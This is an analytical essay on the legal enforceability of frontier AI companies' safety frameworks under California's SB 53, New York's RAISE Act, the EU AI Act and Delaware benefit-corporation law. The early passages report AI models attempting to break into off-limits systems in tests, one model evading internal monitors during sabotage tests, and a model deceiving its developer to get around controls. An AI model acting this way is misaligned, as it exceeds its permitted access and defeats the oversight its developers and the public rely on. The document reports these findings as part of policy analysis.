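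The evidence for releasing Astra was mixed. OpenAI reported that the model refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face attack, Sol tried to break into off-limits systems in 56% of tests and Astra never did. OpenAI also restricted access to the most advanced hacking functions. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's, and that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to commit sabotage. That weakens one of the safeguards the release depended on. OpenAI weighed this evidence itself and decided the risk was low enough.

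In November, OpenAI also rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity. If the company's August requirements count as the Critical standard, neither that rating nor any later Critical rating for cybersecurity triggers a new halt.

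## When does a statute make a company's own framework enforceable?

A company's framework becomes enforceable when a statute requires the company to follow it and gives someone the power to act if the company doesn't. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, does this. New York has passed a similar law that takes effect in January 2027. Both states let companies decide most of what they promise in their frameworks. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to reduce severe risks whatever they promise.

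### What SB 53 requires

According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), SB 53 was the first American state law aimed at potentially catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Its full duties apply to a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a company "shall write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. This broadly means a risk that one incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

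The words "comply with" turn a broken promise into a broken law. The other main duties mostly concern disclosure.

| Subject | What a large developer must do | What the law leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | Describe its approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and risks from internal use | The company chooses the thresholds and safeguards |
| Amendments | Review the framework yearly, and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days | Nobody has to approve the change or hear of it beforehand |
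| New models | Publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results by the time of release | The company may redact trade secrets and security details, but must keep the originals for five years |
| Internal use | Send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its risk assessments every three months | The company may set another reasonable schedule |
| Public statements | Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework | Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt |
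| Critical safety incidents | Report them within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The definition covers few incidents |

Under California's SB 53, a company that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The same limit applies to false statements, missing documents and unreported incidents. Only the state's attorney general can sue for these penalties. SB 53 doesn't define what counts as one violation, so a court may have to decide whether each day of a release that the framework forbids is a separate violation.

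Late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and added the exemption for good-faith statements, according to a California Assembly analysis. The new maximum is 0.2% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company subject to the full duties.

The good-faith exemption covers only the ban on false statements. A company that sincerely misreads its framework may escape a penalty for saying it complied, but the exemption doesn't excuse the failure to comply. This distinction would matter in a case like the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, in which OpenAI called a clause in its own framework ambiguous.

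### One model under two frameworks

Suppose two companies set the same capability threshold, X. A model is above X if it helps untrained people complete at least 40% of the steps in a weapon-making test. Company A's framework reads, "We will not deploy a model above threshold X." Company B's reads, "If a model is above threshold X, leadership may consider delaying deployment." Each company tests a model, records a result of 46%, and releases the model the next day.

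| What the attorney general has to prove | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| The company has to follow this framework | Its size and its published text | Its size and its published text |
| The model was above X | The company's own result of 46% | The company's own result of 46% |
| The company did something the framework forbids | It released the model | Impossible, since the framework forbids nothing |
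| Penalty for failing to comply | Up to $1 million per violation | None |

Even proof that Company B's leaders never discussed a delay wouldn't show a violation, because the clause says only that they "may" consider one. If it said "will consider", the attorney general could at least look for evidence of a discussion.

Company A could weaken the case against it by adding "in our judgement" to its threshold. The attorney general would then have to prove that the company judged the model to be above X and released it anyway, or that it only pretended to judge. Proving either would probably require internal messages or a witness.

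The two companies acted the same way and exposed the public to the same danger, yet only Company A broke the law. Its lawyers could remove that legal risk by replacing "will not" with "may consider", which would not change how safe any model is. Companies would be most tempted to make this change to promises that could become expensive to keep, such as a pause clause.

The low maximum penalty weakens this incentive, but it also weakens enforcement. If a month's delay would cost Company A $100 million in sales, a $1 million penalty gives it little reason either to wait or to delete the promise. The embarrassment of losing to the attorney general may matter more to the company than the money.

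### Limits on vague drafting

Company B couldn't publish that one sentence as its whole framework. It would also have to explain how it sets thresholds, applies safeguards in response to test results, and reviews before release whether those safeguards are adequate. If it left these out, the attorney general could seek a penalty against it for failing to publish a "compliant document". But SB 53 only requires a company to describe its approach, so Company B could fully describe a lax one.

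Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify* that California still has to settle how detailed a framework must be. They describe SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy, with companies designing their own practices and public bodies checking their claims. A lax but honest framework serves that purpose better than a strict one the company ignores, because legislators can see what it leaves out.

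Another limit is that a company that changes "will not" to "may consider" must publish the new wording and a reason for it, though it can still choose a convenient time for the change. Suppose Company A amends its framework on 1 March, releases the model on 2 March, and publishes the amendment on 30 March. The attorney general could argue that on 2 March the company still had to follow the old text, because that was the published version. Company A could reply that the 30-day period lets a change take effect before the public sees it. The attorney general's reading fits the law's purpose better, but Company A can avoid the argument by publishing its amendment and releasing the model on the same day. Anthropic changed its security standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, which would have satisfied this rule if the company had published the change with a justification.

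A company can violate the ban on false statements even if its framework is vaguely worded. If Company B announced that its leaders had carefully weighed a delay when they had never discussed one, the attorney general could pursue the company for this, even though the framework didn't require them to discuss it.

Employees may be the best source of evidence for such a case. SB 53 forbids retaliation against staff responsible for handling critical safety risks if they report a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. Workers who suffer retaliation can sue, and this is the main part of the law that private individuals can enforce. The protection doesn't cover reports to outside evaluators. This gap may matter, because Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* cites a report that OpenAI fired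 three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. OpenAI said the employees had mishandled sensitive information.

### New York's RAISE Act and the European code

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary. Hochul had objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. The amendment brought the act close to SB 53. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, so that a first violation can cost a company $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's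 *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely*.

In the EU, the AI Act sets the binding duties. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a recognized way to show that they meet them. Signing the code is optional. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. A company that refuses must still obey the act and show its compliance another way.

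| | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | In force since January 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, with fines available from August 2026 |
| Covered models | Above 10^26 operations | The same, if developed, deployed or operating in New York | General-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
| The framework | Publish it and comply with it | The same, but describe practices "in detail" | Signatories write one, follow it and give it to the EU's AI Office |
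| Required whatever the framework promises | Release and incident reports, and no misleading statements | The same, plus registration with the state | Test models, reduce systemic risks, secure the models and report serious incidents |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
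| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a state office for registration | European Commission |

New York's act deals with vague drafting slightly better because it includes the phrase "in detail". A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can also write rules under the act and consider further reporting requirements. The amended text, published by the New York State Senate, bars a large developer from operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. But that statement covers the company's identity, owners and contacts, so a company can meet this requirement and still have a weak framework.

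Both states considered a stricter rule. The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 barred large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendment removed that ban. California's SB 1047 had a similar ban, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. Under either ban, Company B would have had to defend the safety of its release despite the word "may" in its framework.

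The EU AI Act requires a provider to assess and mitigate systemic risks even if its framework doesn't promise to. Signatories to the EU's code of practice also agree to go ahead with a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. They write their own criteria for what is acceptable, as American companies do, but the Commission can investigate whether the result satisfies the act. It can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and it can fine a company with $20 billion in turnover up to $600 million.

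### Which document does the law reach?

OpenAI and Anthropic each have two safety frameworks, one for legal compliance and one that they describe as going further. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary commitment. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 and identifies it as both its framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU code. OpenAI also still uses its Preparedness Framework.

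The two OpenAI documents overlap but make different promises.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Most dangerous level | "Halt further development" until a safety standard exists | No express duty to halt development |
| Release | A High model "must have" safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk | A model "is not deployed" if its remaining risk is above acceptable levels, unless further measures sufficiently minimize it |
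| Competitors | Requirements can drop under four conditions | No competitor clause |
| Outside experts | Test the model if OpenAI thinks this warranted, available and feasible | OpenAI "may" seek their input |
| Internal use | Misalignment safeguards for wide internal use of some High models | Covers internal use "in some cases" |

The compliance document describes its top tiers for cyberattacks and biological weapons in nearly the same words as the Critical level in the Preparedness Framework, but it leaves out the duty to halt, OpenAI's firmest promise for that level. It says that OpenAI may approve a model for continued development where the remaining risk is acceptable. It doesn't explicitly ban continuing where the risk is unacceptable, though the attorney general could argue that the permission implies such a ban.

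Much of the document is in the present tense, as in "is not deployed". In an ordinary policy, such a sentence could describe what the company usually does. SB 53 probably gives it more force, because the company must describe its practices and then comply with the description. The law does not make a sentence saying that OpenAI "may" consult experts more binding, since OpenAI complies with it whether or not it consults them.

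OpenAI could reasonably argue that the attorney general can enforce only the Frontier Governance Framework, since SB 53 refers to a company's "own frontier AI framework" and OpenAI has identified that document as its framework. The attorney general could reply that the law defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, which describes the Preparedness Framework well. The attorney general could also point out that OpenAI says the two documents "together describe" its practices, and refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how it governs deployment.

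OpenAI's position seems stronger on the main point. SB 53 requires a single framework that covers ten subjects, and a company that has published one should be able to publish other policies without making each of them legally binding. The reference to the appendix might make the rules on who approves a release enforceable, but extending it to the duty to halt would be hard to justify. By the same reasoning, SB 53 would not cover Anthropic's conditional promises to delay, because they are in the Responsible Scaling Policy. No court appears to have ruled on any of these questions.

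The ban on misleading statements is broader, since it covers any statement the company makes about how it manages catastrophic risk. If OpenAI said it had followed the Preparedness Framework when it knew it hadn't, the attorney general could take action over that statement. Breaking the framework without making a false claim about it would be harder to punish.

A good argument for keeping two documents is that a company might publish fewer ambitions if it had to defend each one in court. The voluntary document also gives staff and critics a higher standard to cite. But the attorney general may be unable to enforce the promises in the voluntary documents, which are the ones the public has heard most about.

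Legal duties have also strengthened parts of the compliance document. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025, but its compliance document covers harmful manipulation, one of the risks that the EU code requires signatories to address. OpenAI's approach to that risk is still "exploratory" and has no defined tiers. The company says it "will draft and implement a remediation plan" if it finds that it hasn't adhered to the EU code, but it makes no equivalent promise for SB 53.

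### Enforcement and federal pre-emption

As of early December 2026, California doesn't appear to have sued anyone under SB 53. The closest it has come is investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Attorney General Rob Bonta served the company with an investigative subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The department was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California laws. Bonta said his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic, Cheng reported in *Rob Bonta* (2026).

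The attack exposed a gap in SB 53's reporting rules. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state had found that the attack fell below the threshold for mandatory reporting. Most of the law's categories of critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic damage. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Late amendments had narrowed some categories to incidents that cause actual harm, according to the Assembly's analysis. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Pho that choosing the narrower law had been a mistake.

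The reporting threshold doesn't limit the duty to follow a framework, so Bonta could still ask whether OpenAI followed its own. But his public statement, as quoted by Duball, made the broader claim that developers have "a moral and legal responsibility" to prevent their models from carrying out cyberattacks, including during testing. SB 53 has no such general duty, so the investigation may depend partly on other laws.

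Federal law could end the state duties. On 11 December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order relies on Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so overriding one would take a court ruling or an act of Congress. States have kept legislating, and by October 2026 California, New York and Illinois had all enacted frontier AI laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Congress doesn't appear to have overridden them since.

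By its own terms, SB 53 also doesn't apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. If Congress overrode the duty to comply, companies could leave their frameworks online unchanged, but California could no longer penalize a company for ignoring its framework.

### Voluntary federal access and the June order

The federal government has asked AI companies for voluntary promises while using other powers to restrict their models. In September 2026, OpenAI and other developers agreed with the Trump administration to increase internal oversight and accept independent audits. Duball describes the agreement as nonbinding, and Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the companies would have to make the commitments more specific. If a company copied the audit promise into its SB 53 framework, California could enforce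 that promise.

An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government could examine top models up to 30 days before release, and it expressly disclaimed any requirement for a licence. But then, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what companies may supply to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

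That description seems fair, at least for the most capable models. A company may legally decline to give early access, but since June it has known that the government can take a finished model off the market. A refusal may not lead to an export order, but a company with a valuable release ahead has good reason to avoid the risk. The order kept Anthropic's models unavailable for almost three weeks, which probably cost the company more than the $1 million that California can seek for a violation of SB 53.

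The government could act whether or not Anthropic's own framework contained any promise. Vague drafting therefore doesn't limit the Commerce Department's power, but companies and the public can't easily tell what requirements a model has to meet. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the access framework.

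## Does benefit-corporation status oblige directors to put safety first?

Benefit-corporation status doesn't oblige directors to put safety first. Delaware law requires the directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. The law doesn't rank these interests. Directors may give up profit for safety, but courts will rarely require them to.

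### Which AI developers are benefit corporations?

Delaware first allowed companies to become public benefit corporations (PBCs) in 2013. Nearly two dozen PBCs now trade publicly or plan to, according to *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations*, a summary by the law firm Weil. Two are leading AI developers.

| Company | Status | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Delaware PBC, listed since November 2026 | To "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity" |
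| OpenAI | Delaware PBC since October 2025, still private | Its mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity |
| xAI | Nevada benefit corporation from 2023, gave up the status by 2024 | None since then |

Google's parent Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon are ordinary corporations.

Anthropic has changed its stated purpose once. Willison (2026) quotes the 2021 certificate of incorporation, which included the phrase "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". The later version places more emphasis on the long term, but neither mentions safety. The closest word is "responsibly", which describes how the company should develop AI, so developing AI is itself part of the stated benefit.

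A director can argue that moving fast serves the mission. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, Anthropic's founders believed that the company could lead on safety only if it also led in technology and sales. On that view, releasing a model on schedule both brings in money and advances the public benefit. A director who wants to delay the release has to interpret the mission statement differently, and the law doesn't determine which interpretation is right.

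### The duty to balance

The main rules are in section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*.

| Provision | Rule | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 365(a) | The board "shall manage or direct" the company "in a manner that balances" the three interests | Creates the duty |
| 365(b), first part | Directors owe no duty to anyone because of that person's interest in the public benefit or in the company's conduct | Members of the public have no claim |
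| 365(b), second part | A decision satisfies the directors' duties if it is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" | Creates a safe harbour |
| 365(c) | Without a conflict of interest, a failure to balance isn't bad faith or disloyalty for certain purposes, unless the certificate provides otherwise | Protects directors from paying damages |

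In Hohfeld's terms, section 365(a) creates a duty, and section 365(b) limits who holds the matching claim. The directors owe the duty to the company and its shareholders. If a PBC releases a model that helps someone attack a hospital, the patients may be able to sue the company under other laws, but they can't sue the directors for balancing competing interests badly.

Under the safe harbour, a court treats directors as having done their duty if they had the relevant information, had no personal stake in the outcome, and made a decision that a person of sound judgement could have made. The court doesn't assess whether they struck a good balance.

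Delaware lets a company's certificate excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Section 365(c), the last provision in the table, makes a failure to balance excusable too, unless the director has a conflict of interest. Owning the company's shares doesn't create such a conflict by itself. So if the certificate contains the usual clause, a director whose wealth depends on the share price can vote for an early release without owing damages, even if the board never weighed the public's interests.

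Companies and lawyers often describe the duty as a permission. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that Delaware law "expressly permits" directors to balance the three interests and that this gives the board "legal latitude". That wording misstates the statute, which says directors "shall" balance them, but it is close to what a court would enforce. The law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026) describes balancing as both permitted and required, writing that PBC directors "can and must" do it.

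At least every two years, a PBC must also give its shareholders a statement of its public-benefit objectives, its standards for measuring progress, facts about its progress, and an assessment of that progress. The board chooses the objectives and standards. The company doesn't have to publish the statement unless its certificate or bylaws require it, so this reporting duty is looser than Anthropic's own promise to publish a Risk Report every three to six months.

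### What directors of ordinary corporations owe

PBC status changes a director's position only where it departs from the ordinary rule. The Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears most disputes about Delaware companies, explained that rule at length in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (Laster, 2024).

James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, argued that Meta's directors should take into account any harm the company does to the wider economy to make money, because most investors own shares in many companies and that harm lowers the value of their other shares. He cited news reports that Meta's own research had linked Instagram to teenagers' mental health problems, and that the company had kept changes to Facebook that spread angry and false posts because the changes increased use.

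Vice Chancellor J. Travis Laster dismissed the case. Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation must try to maximize the long-term value of that particular company for its shareholders. They may consider workers, the public or the economy, but only as a means to that end. A company that becomes a "pariah" won't create lasting value, he pointed out, so directors have good reason to consider the harm their company causes. He thought regulation was the right tool for the remaining harm, since companies could incorporate elsewhere if Delaware used its corporate law to restrict them.

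An ordinary board can therefore delay a dangerous model because a disaster would ruin the company. It isn't supposed to delay if the company would come out ahead and only strangers would suffer. This limit is weak in practice, because courts seldom second-guess a board that gives a plausible business reason. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) described the ruling as leaving boards free to reduce the harm their companies do to others, but not obliged to.

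One part of Laster's opinion does restrict AI developers, whether or not they are PBCs. It concerns the duty to obey the law, which is firmer here than the duty to balance. Laster rejected some economists' argument that a company should break a law when the profit exceeds the penalty, quoting an earlier ruling that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers". Directors who knowingly broke California's SB 53 because the penalty was cheaper than a delay would be disloyal to the company, and the usual clause excusing carelessness wouldn't protect them.

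### Selling to the highest bidder

The ordinary rule is strictest when a board sells control of a company. Under the *Revlon* doctrine, from a 1986 case, the directors must then seek the best price reasonably available. They can't accept less from a buyer who would treat the public better.

The sale of Ben & Jerry's to Unilever in 2000 became the standard example. The ice cream company had given 7.5% of its profits to charity and bought from suppliers that employed disadvantaged people. Its founders later said their *Revlon* duties had strongly influenced the decision to sell. Burba recounts in *To “B” or not to “B”* that the company under Unilever stopped donating that share of its profits and laid off a fifth of its staff. The nonprofit B Lab drafted its model law for benefit corporations partly in response to such cases.

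In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Ortutay (2026) reports a similar example from Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley. If Twitter's directors had thought in 2022 that Elon Musk was the wrong person to police public debate, they still couldn't have refused him, because he had offered far more than their advisers said the company was worth. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be a rich buyer who planned to dismiss the safety team.

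### The MPower case

Until July 2026, no Delaware court had ruled directly on the duties of PBC directors. The first decision, *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (Cook, 2026), concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students.

MPower's lending agreements required it to have at least $17 million in cash by 31 January 2025, and it was running short. Two investment firms, Tilden Park and King Street, had already lent it nearly $109 million and together owned 25.5% of its common stock. Tilden Park had chosen two of MPower's directors.

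| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | The two lenders offer MPower $15 million |
| 30 January | They raise the offer to $20 million and ask for the right to turn their existing loans into shares at $2.04 each, later $2.25 |
| 31 January | The board approves the terms but stays free to seek other offers; Tilden Park's two directors don't vote |
| February | The board appoints a committee of three independent directors |
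| 6–15 March | The committee's financial adviser opens the company's records to rival bidders |
| 17 and 20 March | Holders of more than half the shares object and ask for a shareholder vote |
| 28 March | The committee approves the deal, now a loan of about $28 million, without a vote |
| 6 August | Shareholders with nearly 30% of the common stock sue |
| 29 July 2026 | The court dismisses the case |

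The price was about a seventh of the $15.50 a share that investors had paid in 2021. Once the lenders converted their loans, they would own about 85% of the company, and everyone else's share would fall from 74.5% to 15%. The lenders would also appoint seven directors and could veto new shares, new debt and the hiring or firing of managers.

MPower's chief executive and one of its lawyers had recommended a shareholder vote. A group of shareholders had offered to raise $20 million instead, but the adviser rejected the offer. The plaintiffs also complained that the adviser hadn't approached obvious candidates, such as the large student lender Sallie Mae.

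If the company had been an ordinary corporation, these facts would have supported at least a serious argument that its directors had failed to seek the best price. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook ruled that PBC directors have no duty to get the best price. A rule that makes price the only goal conflicts with a statute that requires directors to balance price against other interests.

*Revlon* also affects how closely a court examines a sale. Judges usually defer to a board's business decisions, but in a sale of control they apply "enhanced scrutiny" and ask whether the directors acted reasonably. Cook thought a version of this test, which he proposed calling "PBC" enhanced scrutiny, might still apply, because the temptations in a sale don't disappear when the company is a PBC. A court using it might ask whether the directors balanced the three interests reasonably. Cook left open whether the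 test applies, but added that these plaintiffs would almost certainly have lost under it.

He didn't have to decide because the safe harbour settled the case. The plaintiffs had to state facts suggesting that the committee's decision fell outside it:

- **Disinterested:** The plaintiffs conceded that all three committee members were independent.
- **Informed:** The plaintiffs complained only about the search for a better deal, which concerns the shareholders' money. They didn't claim that the committee had failed to inform itself about the students or about MPower's public benefit.
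- **Sound judgement:** Cook treated this as the old test for corporate waste, under which a company must "get nothing whatsoever for what it gave". MPower had received money it badly needed.

The safe harbour also protected the lenders. The law deemed the directors to have done their duty, so there was no breach the lenders could have helped cause.

### A case about money

Cook didn't find that the committee had balanced anything. The plaintiffs argued that it hadn't, but first did so in a later brief. According to Morrison Foerster, their complaint used the words "public benefit" only once, to describe what kind of company MPower was. Cook held that they couldn't add the claim at that stage and had offered no facts to support it.

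The plaintiffs answered that there was no record of any balancing to cite. Cook replied that they could have asked for one. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets shareholders with a proper purpose inspect certain company records, but the plaintiffs hadn't tried to. If they had obtained the committee's minutes and found no mention of students or of the public benefit, their argument would have been much stronger.

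This is the most useful part of the ruling for anyone who wants to hold an AI company's board to its mission, but boards can also use it to protect themselves. Both Morrison Foerster and Wachtell Lipton advise PBC directors to record that they considered all three interests. A board that takes the duty seriously will leave such a record anyway, but a board could also create one by adding a paragraph to its minutes after a two-minute discussion, and a court would struggle to tell the two boards apart.

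The ruling is unclear on how much a plaintiff has to show. Cook wrote that a plaintiff must give reason to think that the directors failed to inform themselves "as to the three interests". Morrison Foerster suggests that a director might therefore have a defence after considering only one of them. That reading would make the public benefit almost irrelevant, since a board could study the price, ignore the other two interests and still count as informed. The duty covers all three interests, so a serious failure on any one ought to be enough, though nobody in the case had to argue the point.

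The waste test is also poorly suited to a case about safety, because it depends on what the company received, and a dangerous model that sells well earns a lot of revenue. The statute's wording is broader, since the test is whether any person of sound judgement would approve the decision. A plaintiff could argue that no such person would approve a serious risk of mass death in exchange for a quarter's revenue. Cook had no reason to consider that argument in a dispute over a loan.

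Lawyers who advise companies have mostly welcomed the decision. Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, conclude that an informed and disinterested board with a rational purpose should have "significant protection and flexibility". That seems right, and the protection applies whichever interest the board favours.

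### Who can sue

Under section 367, shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing requirement only if they together own at least 2% of the company's shares on the day they file. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, the threshold is 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less.

For a company worth $500 billion, the difference is enormous:

| | Private | Listed |
|---|---|---|
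| 2% of the shares | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Alternative threshold | None | $2 million |
| Minimum holding needed to sue | $10 billion | $2 million |
| Share of the company | 2% | 0.0004% |

Listing the company cuts the minimum holding by a factor of 5,000. The $2 million alternative helps plaintiffs only at listed companies worth more than $100 million, because 2% of a smaller company is already worth less than $2 million.

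OpenAI is still private, so probably only its nonprofit parent and a few very large investors could meet the threshold alone. Those investors have put in billions of dollars and are unlikely to sue the company for being too eager for revenue. At Anthropic, the threshold fell to $2 million when its shares began trading. A pension fund could easily meet it, and so could small investors who pooled their shares. Some Anthropic employees, including people who work on safety, probably own that much.

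A plaintiff who meets the threshold must still satisfy the other rules for suing on a company's behalf, which generally include having owned shares at the time of the disputed decision. Even if the plaintiff wins, directors usually won't owe damages, so the plaintiff can realistically hope for no more than an order that stops the decision or sends it back to the board.

Section 367's ownership threshold covers only suits over the balancing requirement. A shareholder who accused directors of knowingly breaking SB 53 would be enforcing a different duty, so the threshold probably wouldn't apply. Small shareholders may therefore have a better chance with that kind of suit than with one over balancing.

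### The model statute and its enforcement proceeding

Many other states based their laws on B Lab's model, which requires directors to "consider" how their decisions affect shareholders, workers, customers, the community and the environment, among others. Burba points out that the model includes no guidance on how to consider these interests or which should come first.

The *B Lab Statutory Model* creates a lawsuit called a "benefit enforcement proceeding" for claims that a company has failed to pursue its public benefit or that someone has violated a duty under the law. This is the only way to bring such a claim, and the company never owes money damages for failing to deliver the benefit. In the version that the District of Columbia adopted, the company may bring the proceeding itself, or a shareholder, a director or certain others may bring it on the company's behalf.

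| | Ordinary Delaware corporation | Delaware PBC | Model statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| What directors must do | Seek the company's long-term value for its shareholders | Balance three interests | Consider a list of affected groups |
| Who can sue over the public benefit | Nobody, since there isn't one | Shareholders above the threshold | The company, shareholders, directors and a few others |
| Can the public sue under this law? | No | No | No, unless the company's own documents allow it |
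| Money damages | Possible for disloyalty or bad faith | Unlikely without a conflict of interest | None from the company for failing to deliver the benefit |

The model legislation lets a director sue without owning shares, so one worried director could ask a court to review a release that the rest of the board had approved. It also lets a company name additional people in its governing documents who can sue, so an AI developer could in principle give that right to an outside evaluator. Delaware's law has no equivalent list of people who can sue.

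Both systems bar the public from suing, although the public is supposed to benefit. They do so for practical reasons. An AI company's stated beneficiary is all of humanity, and if anyone on Earth could sue, its board would spend much of its time in court. The board might also be more reluctant to adopt a public purpose in the first place.

Some scholars have proposed a middle course, in which outsiders could enforce a benefit corporation's purpose in limited circumstances. Burba would let outsiders sue if they belonged to a small, identifiable group with a special interest in the benefit, and would let others ask the state attorney general to act in particularly bad cases. To discourage nuisance suits, outsiders would have to meet a higher standard of proof. Lacovara argued in *Strange Creatures* (2011) that directors of benefit corporations owe a "duty of obedience" to the stated purpose,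 as directors of nonprofits do, and that outsiders might be able to enforce it in some states. Delaware's statute, passed two years later, rules out any duty to the beneficiaries. Neither proposal would fit an AI company easily, since the people at risk from a catastrophe aren't a small group and nobody can identify them in advance.

### One release decision, four boards

A hypothetical case shows how the duty would work for an AI developer. A listed PBC has a new model that could earn $8 billion in the next six months. Its safety team has warned in a report that the model can plan attacks on power grids and that the safeguards need another six months of work. The company's certificate contains the usual clause excusing directors from damages.

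| What the board does | What shareholders complain about | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the report and delays the release | The lost $8 billion | The safe harbour protects the directors |
| Reads the report and releases the model | The danger to the public | The safe harbour probably protects the directors |
| Releases the model without asking about safety | The board was uninformed | The safe harbour probably fails, but the directors owe no damages |
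| Releases the model after a director accepts a private payment from a customer who wants it | The conflict of interest | The safe harbour fails for that director, who may owe damages |

The first two boards had the same information and made opposite decisions, and the law treats them alike because the statute allows directors to put safety first but doesn't require them to. The first board has more legal protection than it would at an ordinary corporation, though perhaps not much more. An ordinary board could usually defend the delay by arguing that an attack on the grid would destroy the company's reputation. PBC status helps most when that argument isn't available, for example because nobody could trace the attack back to the model.

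The third board is the only one that breaks the duty to balance through carelessness alone. A court could order it to reconsider, but the directors could then meet, read the report, and approve the same release, documenting their decision more carefully. A clause that says a company "will consider" pausing has the same weakness, because it requires the company to consider a pause but not to make one.

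If a shareholder complained about the cost of Anthropic's November 2026 training delay, the directors would have a strong defence. But if Anthropic had started training on schedule, section 365 would have given shareholders almost no chance of forcing a delay.

The statute also can't protect a board from pressure outside the courtroom. Shareholders can sell their shares, or replace directors if they have enough votes. The Irish Times reported in *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) that Anthropic expected to spend its first years on the market asking investors for patience while it spent billions. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company also told investors its business would lose to rivals if it didn't get AI to help build better AI. A director who weighs shareholders' financial interests will find a strong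 case for speed in that filing. Anthropic's founders and its Long-Term Benefit Trust can shield the board from some of this pressure, but their power comes from the company's share structure, not PBC law.

Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test would come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". The statute permits directors to accept that cost but does not require them to.

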